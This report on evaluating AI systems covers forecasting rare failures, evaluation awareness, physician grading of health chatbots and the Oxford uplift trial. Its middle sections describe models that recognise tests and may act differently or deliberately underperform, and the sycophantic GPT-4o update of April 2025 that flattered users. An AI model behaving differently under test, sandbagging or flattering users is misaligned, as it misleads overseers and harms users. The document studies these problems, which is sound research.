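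Even a very large random sample can miss rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, an automated audit of about 700,000 samples from real use found no new kind of misbehaviour. If a particular known failure never appeared in a sample of that size, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 230,000. Williams and colleagues claim a looser bound of about one in 35,000, because they assume that the audit can reliably pick out a new behaviour only if it appears at least ten times, and because they allow for as many as ten new behaviours at once. At ten million conversations a day, a behaviour just under that bound could still occur nearly 300 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulation would probably miss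 it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer can learn more from a test that finds no failure by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, its chance of causing a failure on a single try. A tester who tries two prompts once each may get two refusals, even if one prompt would cause a failure once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. The tester can't tell them apart from those refusals, though the first prompt is a much clearer warning.

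Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to define several kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts that people send. It describes the most effective attack that anyone happens to try. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n prompts works when people send each of them once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

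where p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first prompt, and so on. The two can be very different. If people send 10,000 prompts and each has a one in 10,000 chance of working, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is about 63%.

The developer can't measure either risk directly before release, because the most dangerous prompts are probably missing from the test. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous they will be from the worst prompts that the test does contain. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

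ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit best. Among n prompts, the worst should be roughly the one that only a share 1/n of all prompts would beat. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for ψ gives its expected score, which converts back into a probability.

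Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts on the health chatbot. The fitted line puts the elicitation probability at 10⁻⁴ for a prompt at the edge of the worst 1 in 100, and at 10⁻³ for one at the edge of the worst 1 in 1,000. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of prompts increases tenfold. Because the line is straight, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts. For the worst of 100,000, it is about 2%, or once in 50 tries, compared with once in 1,000 for the most effective prompt in the test.

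The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that pattern for language models but don't prove it, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

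To check the forecasting method, researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They split the prompts into small sets, representing testing, and larger sets, representing real use. They then used the small sets to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in the larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast this risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

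Across all test sizes, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts came that close. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of roughly 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points.

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe system. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. A method that erred equally in both directions would underestimate about half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk. Still, a developer who relied on it without a safety margin would be too optimistic about one time in three.

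In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a telling keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would work on more than half of tries.

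The method's main assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. It accounts for real use involving more prompts than the test, but not different kinds of prompts. Attackers might break this assumption by changing their approach when their first attempts fail. Ordinary users might too, for example if a news story about a new weight-loss drug sends thousands of people to the health chatbot with questions that no test included. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which would help, although people's questions may still change later. They did not test how accurate the forecasts remain after such a change.

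### Later tests of the method and its main assumption

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how likely a model is to give any harmful answer. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful ones often, and weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. It requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems.

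The same researchers also confirmed that asking the same question repeatedly exposes many more failures. Without any special attack, the openly available model Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions on a single try, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 tries each.

Wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. One request had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but its most effective rewording had a 19% chance. Finding no failure with one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, even if a reader would consider them the same question.

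Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the requests at random, so both groups came from the same distribution, and many requests in one group were probably rewordings of requests in the other. Their experiment supports the use of extreme value theory but doesn't test the main assumption. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which trains AI agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast with the Jones method, also splits its training tasks at random.

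There is evidence that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start from a precisely defined, artificial distribution of prompts. They draw a random sample, keep the prompts with the most severe results, search for similar ones, and repeat. They record the share kept at each stage, so they can calculate how rare the final prompts are. For example, if three stages each kept the worst tenth, the final prompts would represent the worst thousandth of the original distribution.

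Eshra and colleagues applied this to answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. Their estimates for the same models varied substantially from one distribution of prompts to another, so a failure probability always depends on the prompts as well as the model. They warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in real use.

Williams and colleagues came closest to testing the main assumption when they used conversations with one model to predict the behaviour of the next. They estimated separately how much error came from changes in what people asked and how much from flaws in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, their largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for a chatbot whose users and features change slowly. However, the study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and it covered successive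 versions of similar models. It also measured failure rates directly, so it can't show whether a forecast of much rarer failures would stay accurate under the same changes.

### When the model can tell that it is being tested

So far we have assumed that a model behaves the same way in a test as in any other conversation. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, finding no failure may not tell us how it will behave in real use, even when the topics and people in the test are typical. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

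*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

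The exact scores depend on how researchers ask and which records they use. Questions that worked well for one model could make another appear less aware of being tested than it was. Models were also more likely to accept a conversation as real if a Claude model had written the replies, so some of the measured difference between tests and real use may come from writing style.

Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, but 5.38% of real ones. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled simulations built from real conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real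 use. Starting from real conversations may therefore reduce both problems, since the prompts are more typical and contain fewer clues.

Those results show that a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted. Williams and colleagues also used a program to read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. In tests for deception and similar misconduct, the model wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. These figures are best treated as minimums, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

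Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested and found that its rate of covert actions changed. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. This is a correlation, and a suspicious request could prompt both the remark and the caution. When Knecht and colleagues (2026) made changes like Schoen's to openly available reasoning models, the models' answers changed little or not at all.

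The two experiments may have produced conflicting results because they used different models and measured different things. Recognising a test and acting on it may also be separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that they are. If so, a high score on a recognition benchmark would be weak evidence that a model acts differently in tests. The same paper describes a model that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that a gap between behaviour in tests and in real use can exist, and that researchers can sometimes remove it during testing. But Hua and colleagues created the gap themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how common such gaps are in released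 products.

It is also unclear whether a test would make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. It might also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than behaviour in tests.

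*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the organisation considered its own tests unreliable. That decision is not evidence that the model behaved badly outside the tests.

Most of this research concerns deception and other misconduct, and it offers little guidance on whether the health chatbot would give patients worse medical answers than it gives testers. The company could ask the chatbot the same medical questions in two forms, as neat exam questions and as patients would type them. If the answers to the patients' versions were worse, the cause might be evaluation awareness, or it might be that hurried, incomplete messages are harder to answer well. To separate the two, the company could ask the patients' versions again, adding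 only a clear sign that the conversation is a test.

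## How specialists judge a system's answers

To find out whether the health chatbot gives patients worse answers than it gives testers, someone has to judge the answers. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but judging whether a reply to a frightened parent is accurate, complete and suitably urgent takes medical knowledge. Developers therefore ask specialists to judge the replies, or to write the criteria a program uses to grade them.

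### Four tasks for a specialist

When a company announces that physicians helped to test its chatbot, they may have done any of four things.

The specialists who judge the answers may also have written the test cases. For example, a cardiologist could write a message from a man with chest pain who thinks he has indigestion. Their choice of cases limits what the test can find. If nobody writes a message from a pregnant woman, the test provides no evidence about advice in pregnancy.

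Specialists may have set the correct answers, as physicians did for the Oxford trial. A correct answer can depend on where the patient lives. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 health consultations from an international benchmark to Japan, where the ambulance number, the available medicines and some guidelines differ. They graded answers from 18 language models with both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation of the originals. The models kept roughly the same ranking, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the same grading.

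The physicians may have graded the chatbot's answers, often with a rubric, a list of criteria to check one at a time. Or they may have talked to the chatbot before release and reported whatever struck them as wrong. These open-ended opinions are hard to turn into numbers, but they can reveal problems that nobody had listed.

Companies often combine these tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies, some analysed the model's replies or rated their safety, and some advised on the general approach. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many people judged any particular reply.

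### How a rubric becomes a score

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message from the user. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave every criterion between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for things a good answer should contain and negative points for errors.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a doctor writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and blood pressure that is still falling after treatment with clotting factor. The answer came from an AI medical assistant made by the researchers' own company, so the example is more useful for explaining the scoring than for judging the product.

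| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The score for a conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

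which here is −3/25, or −0.12. If the answer had opened by telling the doctor to call for emergency help, it would have gained the first 10 points and avoided the penalty, for a score of 17/25, or 0.68. A single missing sentence made a difference of 0.80. Through the points, the physicians who wrote the rubric decided how much that sentence mattered compared with the dose.

A model's overall score is the average of its scores across all conversations. Hisada and colleagues set a negative average to zero, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) does the same. Ravichandran and colleagues instead set each negative conversation score to zero before averaging. For two conversations with scores of −0.12 and 0.60, the first procedure gives 0.24 and the second gives 0.30. Two companies could therefore publish different scores for identical answers, and the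 second procedure hides how bad the worst answers were.

With about 11 criteria per conversation, a full test of one model requires more than 50,000 judgements. OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to make them. For each judgement, it reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. So physicians have usually written the criteria behind a new model's HealthBench score but have not read the model's answers.

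### Errors that a rubric does not anticipate

A rubric can only reward or penalise what its criteria mention. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took one model's answers to questions from a 500-question subset of HealthBench and had another model plant a single clinical error in a copy of each, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient should not take. They planted the errors without reference to the rubric, then graded both versions with the benchmark's rubric and grader.

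The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. A perfect rubric would get 1, and a coin toss about 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with only about two criteria per question, got close to 0.5.

Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the pairs, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the planted error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses mattered, but these were among the errors that the rubrics detected worst. This is probably because a criterion may reward an answer for recommending the right drug but not specify the dose. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored almost the same as the safe version.

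More specific criteria help. In a separate experiment, removing the criteria that checked particular facts lowered the result for hard-to-spot errors from 0.792 to 0.662. But nobody can list in advance every fact a chatbot might get wrong. Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that searched for evidence on each claim in an answer. In pairs the rubric had scored as ties, the program flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and the researchers could not tell how many of those flags were false alarms.

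These errors were artificial, and chatbots may make other kinds in practice. Still, the experiment shows that an answer can score high on a rubric and contain a dangerous mistake. Farrow and colleagues recommend using automated grading alongside clinical review, not in place of it. That seems right, since a physician who read the whole answer would probably notice a hundredfold overdose.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

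A physician's judgement of an answer is less useful if another physician would have judged it differently. Researchers check for this by having two or more people judge the same answers.

Suppose two physicians read the same 100 answers from the health chatbot. Each flags 10 as unsafe, but only five of the answers they flag are the same. Their raw agreement is 90%, because they both flag five answers and both pass 85. Yet they agree on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged.

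Most of the agreement comes from the many answers that both pass, and they would agree on most of these even if they flagged answers at random. Two people who each flag 10% at random both flag an answer 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. They agree by chance on 82% of answers. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the two physicians,

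κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The specialists' kappa of 0.44 is 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which counts as moderate by a common convention.

The same raw agreement can give a very different kappa. If each physician had flagged 50 answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the share of answers that reviewers flagged. High agreement on either measure also doesn't mean the reviewers are right, because two physicians can share the same mistaken belief.

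### How far specialists agree

HealthBench includes an unusually large set of physician judgements, which Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed independently in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In 60,896 judgements, 186 physicians decided whether answers met 34 general criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. By a rough calculation, kappa is a little under 0.4.

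OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians using a measure called macro-F1. For a verdict such as "not met", the F1 score combines the share of the physicians' "not met" verdicts that the grader also gave and the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which stops the more common verdict from dominating. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of a maximum of 1. Borgohain and Mariathas report scores from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic, for physicians compared with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries in Google's search results, repeated the GPT-4.1 comparison on a sample of the same data and obtained a similar score of 0.707.

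The automated grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. This is a good reason to use it for work that would otherwise take physicians thousands of hours. However, the comparison covers only the 34 general criteria, not the thousands that physicians wrote for particular conversations. It also can't reveal an error that no criterion addresses.

Physicians disagreed much more when a conversation lacked information. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where other physicians had noted missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where they had noted no uncertainty. Where the medical evidence was unsettled, the rate was only 13.4%. Perhaps physicians easily agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unclear, but make different guesses about facts the patient left out. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in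 disagreement, though, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may come from inconsistency in individual physicians' judgments, which can't be checked because no physician judged the same case twice.

Specialists also disagree in fields other than AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examining breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but 48% for one borderline type of abnormality.

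Agreement among specialists matters especially in conversations about mental illness, where a bad reply could contribute to a death. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm, other serious mental health problems, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new GPT-5 model than from the earlier GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, a rate OpenAI described as fair.

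OpenAI's announcement does not give the share of replies that the clinicians considered undesirable, so kappa cannot be calculated. An agreement rate of 74% would correspond to a kappa of 0.48 if they rejected half the replies, but only 0.19 if they rejected a fifth. The improvement over GPT-4o could be real in either case, because random disagreement tends to shrink the measured difference between two models rather than create one. It would be more concerning if the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, and OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether they did.

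*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement. After practising together for 90 minutes with a detailed rubric, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.27 overall, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. This measure estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies. Replies about suicide, self-harm and hallucinations were among the most disputed, and replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder were the least disputed.

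Much of the disagreement followed a consistent pattern. For example, psychiatrists rated how clearly each reply stated the limits of what a chatbot can offer. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high mark required the chatbot to explicitly remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the replies this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 96% a 2. Averaging those two ratings gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view.

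Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession. The intraclass correlation also tends to be low when all the replies are of similar quality, because there is little real difference to detect. But the example still shows the risk of treating an average rating as the correct one. Adding reviewers would make the average more stable, but it would not settle what a chatbot ought to say about itself.

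Other studies found that clinicians can agree well, even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. A language model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.81 for physicians who graded answers against a rubric, but between 0.48 and 0.69 when they judged how well an answer had applied the evidence. In Hisada and colleagues' study in Japan, physicians agreed on 75.6% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.51.

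These studies used different reviewers, answers and statistics, so ranking them directly would be unfair, but they suggest that specialists agree more when the question is more concrete. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that compared two large groups of physicians, suggests the same. Its hard cases often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. For the health chatbot, two physicians are more likely to agree on whether a reply tells the patient to call an ambulance than on whether it is "safe". The company could get high agreement by asking only concrete questions, but it would learn less about where physicians disagree.

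### Judging an answer without knowing the reader

As in the bromide case, the safety of an answer can depend on who receives it. If someone asks the health chatbot what to take for back pain, ibuprofen may be a reasonable suggestion for a healthy 30-year-old but a dangerous one for a person with kidney disease.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, examined how much a safety rating changes when the judge knows who is asking. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions about health and personal finance that were based on what people ask on Reddit and contained no personal details. People with a postgraduate degree and self-reported experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several difficulties at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness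 and nobody to help them.

A judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The answers stayed the same, and only the judge's information about the user changed. The answers scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for a highly vulnerable client. Scores dropped for all three models, in both health and finance.

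For clients of low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, too low. For clients of medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower than before, and financial advice scored about the same. The generic rating therefore seemed to fit a fairly secure person, and to overstate safety most for people with the least protection against bad advice.

Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment to test the objection that real users tell a chatbot about themselves and a good chatbot adjusts its advice. They added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts using two rankings. For each topic, about ten professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. The rankings were similar. For health topics,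 the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts.

For highly vulnerable clients, the added facts raised the rating from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The ratings did not differ significantly between facts that professionals considered relevant and facts that users said they would disclose.

The judge in both experiments was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers did not formally validate its ratings against human raters. They refined its instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples, and they acknowledge that the exact size of the drop depends on the judge, the instructions and the scale. The judge may also lower its rating whenever it reads about a poor, ill and isolated person, whatever the advice. The agreement across the three models doesn't rule this out, because the same judge rated them all.

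A stronger test would have physicians rate the same answers with and without a client's profile, and include some clients whose difficulties have nothing to do with the question. If the ratings fell for those clients too, the profile would be influencing the judge for the wrong reason. The HealthBench data offer some human evidence that context matters. Physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases when the conversation lacked sufficient context, compared with 25.8% when it had enough. This suggests that they were filling in missing facts differently, but it doesn't show that they would have lowered their ratings for vulnerable patients.

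A company could apply the lesson to the health chatbot by giving its reviewers several patient profiles for each answer, including one for the patient with kidney disease. This would make review more expensive, and no set of profiles could cover every patient. Even the most detailed profile wouldn't show what the patient did with the advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An open-ended opinion can point to a problem before anyone has a criterion for it. In April 2025, OpenAI received such a warning and released an update anyway, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

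The update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

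Before the release, OpenAI staff with long experience of designing its models talked to the new version, a practice the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The model generally did well on prepared tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

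OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results and favourable user reactions against some testers' vague unease. It released the update because of the positive user signals. The rollout finished on April 25. By that Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

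OpenAI later wrote that the decision was "the wrong call" and that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measures. This is good evidence for open-ended review, because people who knew the model well noticed a change that the prepared tests had missed, before release, when it would have been easiest to act.

The case also shows how weak such a review can be. The testers could not say what was wrong, which gave the company little to investigate and no clear reason to stop the release. OpenAI does not report how often testers say a model feels off when nothing serious is wrong. If they say so before most releases, the remark was a poor warning. These testers were also specialists in how models behave, not in psychology or medicine. A psychiatrist might have recognised the danger in a chatbot that validates a distressed person's doubts, but OpenAI's account gives no way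 to tell.

The company did listen to users, and they approved of the model. But approval was the wrong thing to measure, because a flattering model is likely to win users' approval whether or not it is good for them. Listening to users instead of specialists would therefore not have been enough. Even a test with real people is valid only if the researchers measure the effect they care about.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when other measures looked good. With the new tests, the company can check each release for sycophancy instead of relying on a vague impression. But there will be no test for the next unexpected problem, so the company will again depend on someone noticing it.

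### What a reviewer can tell from an answer

A physician who reads a health chatbot's reply about chest pain can check whether its facts are correct, whether it tells the patient to call an ambulance, and whether it meets medical standards. Someone without medical training could easily miss failures on all three, and a patient may be satisfied with a reply that a physician would recognise as dangerous.

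Those standards often come from clinical guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional with published guidelines, using a language model for much of the work. It found that guidelines supported about 89% of the clinical criteria and contradicted 28 of the 1,135 criteria. A good score on this benchmark therefore mostly shows that answers follow accepted practice. That is valuable, but a patient benefits only if the advice suits the case and the patient acts on it.

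A physician reviewing a chatbot's reply cannot tell from the text alone whether it will help the patient. If it says to "seek urgent care", one patient may call an ambulance while another books an appointment for next week. A third may stop reading before that sentence, or may have described the pain so badly that the chatbot answered the wrong question. The physician can predict some of these problems from experience and may recommend plainer wording, but she has not observed how patients use the reply. This is one reason why the pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared annotators' judgements with those of users.

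## Why a capable model can still leave its users no better off

A patient using a health chatbot has to decide what to tell it, work out what its answer means, and then act on that answer. Any of these steps can go wrong, even if the model is very knowledgeable.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a man with chest pain needs an ambulance. The health chatbot helps him only if he mentions the symptoms that matter, the chatbot recognises an emergency from what he wrote, he understands the reply, and he makes the call. The chance that all of this happens is

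P(good result) = P(tells) × P(answers) × P(understands) × P(acts)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. Say 80% of men in his position mention the important symptoms, the chatbot answers 95% of those men correctly, 70% of the men with a correct answer understand it, and 80% of those who understand it act on it. The chance of a good result is then

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.43

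The chatbot gets fewer than half of the men to call an ambulance, even though none of the four figures looks disastrous. A more knowledgeable model would barely change this. If the chatbot never made a mistake, the share who call would rise only to 45%. It would rise to 51% if 95% of the men mentioned the important symptoms, perhaps because the chatbot asked about them.

Some of the men would have called an ambulance anyway, so the share who call doesn't measure the chatbot's benefit. Researchers need an uplift trial to measure that benefit, comparing what people achieve with and without an AI system.

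Medical benchmarks usually skip the step in which the patient decides what to say. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this omission the "preformulation gap". A benchmark question presents a case that someone has already put into words, while a patient starts with a pain or a worry and has to work out what is worth reporting. In a clinic, the doctor closes this gap by asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients after reading their referral letters and taking their histories. In 66 cases, that diagnosis agreed with the one eventually accepted. A chatbot that waits for patients to volunteer the right facts misses much of the information those doctors got by asking.

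### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report an uplift trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The University of Oxford led the study.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists into one list of relevant conditions. The scenarios contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to choose what to mention.

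The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also put the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

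| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with any of the three models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | no significant difference from participants with a model |

The 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, a news article about the trial. Bean and colleagues report the same gap as odds, with the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times those of participants who used a model. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were.

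The drop from about 95% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much users lost. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is more informative, because those participants faced the same question in the same setting and did better without a model.

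Weak models were part of the problem in choosing the level of care. On their own, the models chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with about 43% for participants across all groups. Even if every participant had copied the model's choice, accuracy would have risen by only about 13 percentage points. A systematic review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, suggests a similarly small margin, with average accuracy on this kind of decision ranging from 58% to 70% for language models and from 47% to 62% for laypeople. The evidence for a communication failure therefore comes mainly from the conditions that participants named, where the models had plenty of knowledge to pass on.

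### Where the right answers went missing

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which helps show where they were lost. GPT-4o named one in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. That drop of 29 percentage points occurred while participants were describing the problem and the model was responding. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so there was a further drop of at least 31 points after the model had mentioned one. Participants may have left out the model's suggestions more often than this drop shows, since some probably named a condition they had thought of themselves.

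A model's knowledge was a poor guide to how well it did in conversation. Command R+ had the lowest score of the three models when tested alone, yet it mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2% of its conversations, compared with 67.0% for Llama 3. That difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that Command R+ did better in conversation. But a developer who chose between the models by their solo scores would not have got better conversations as a result.

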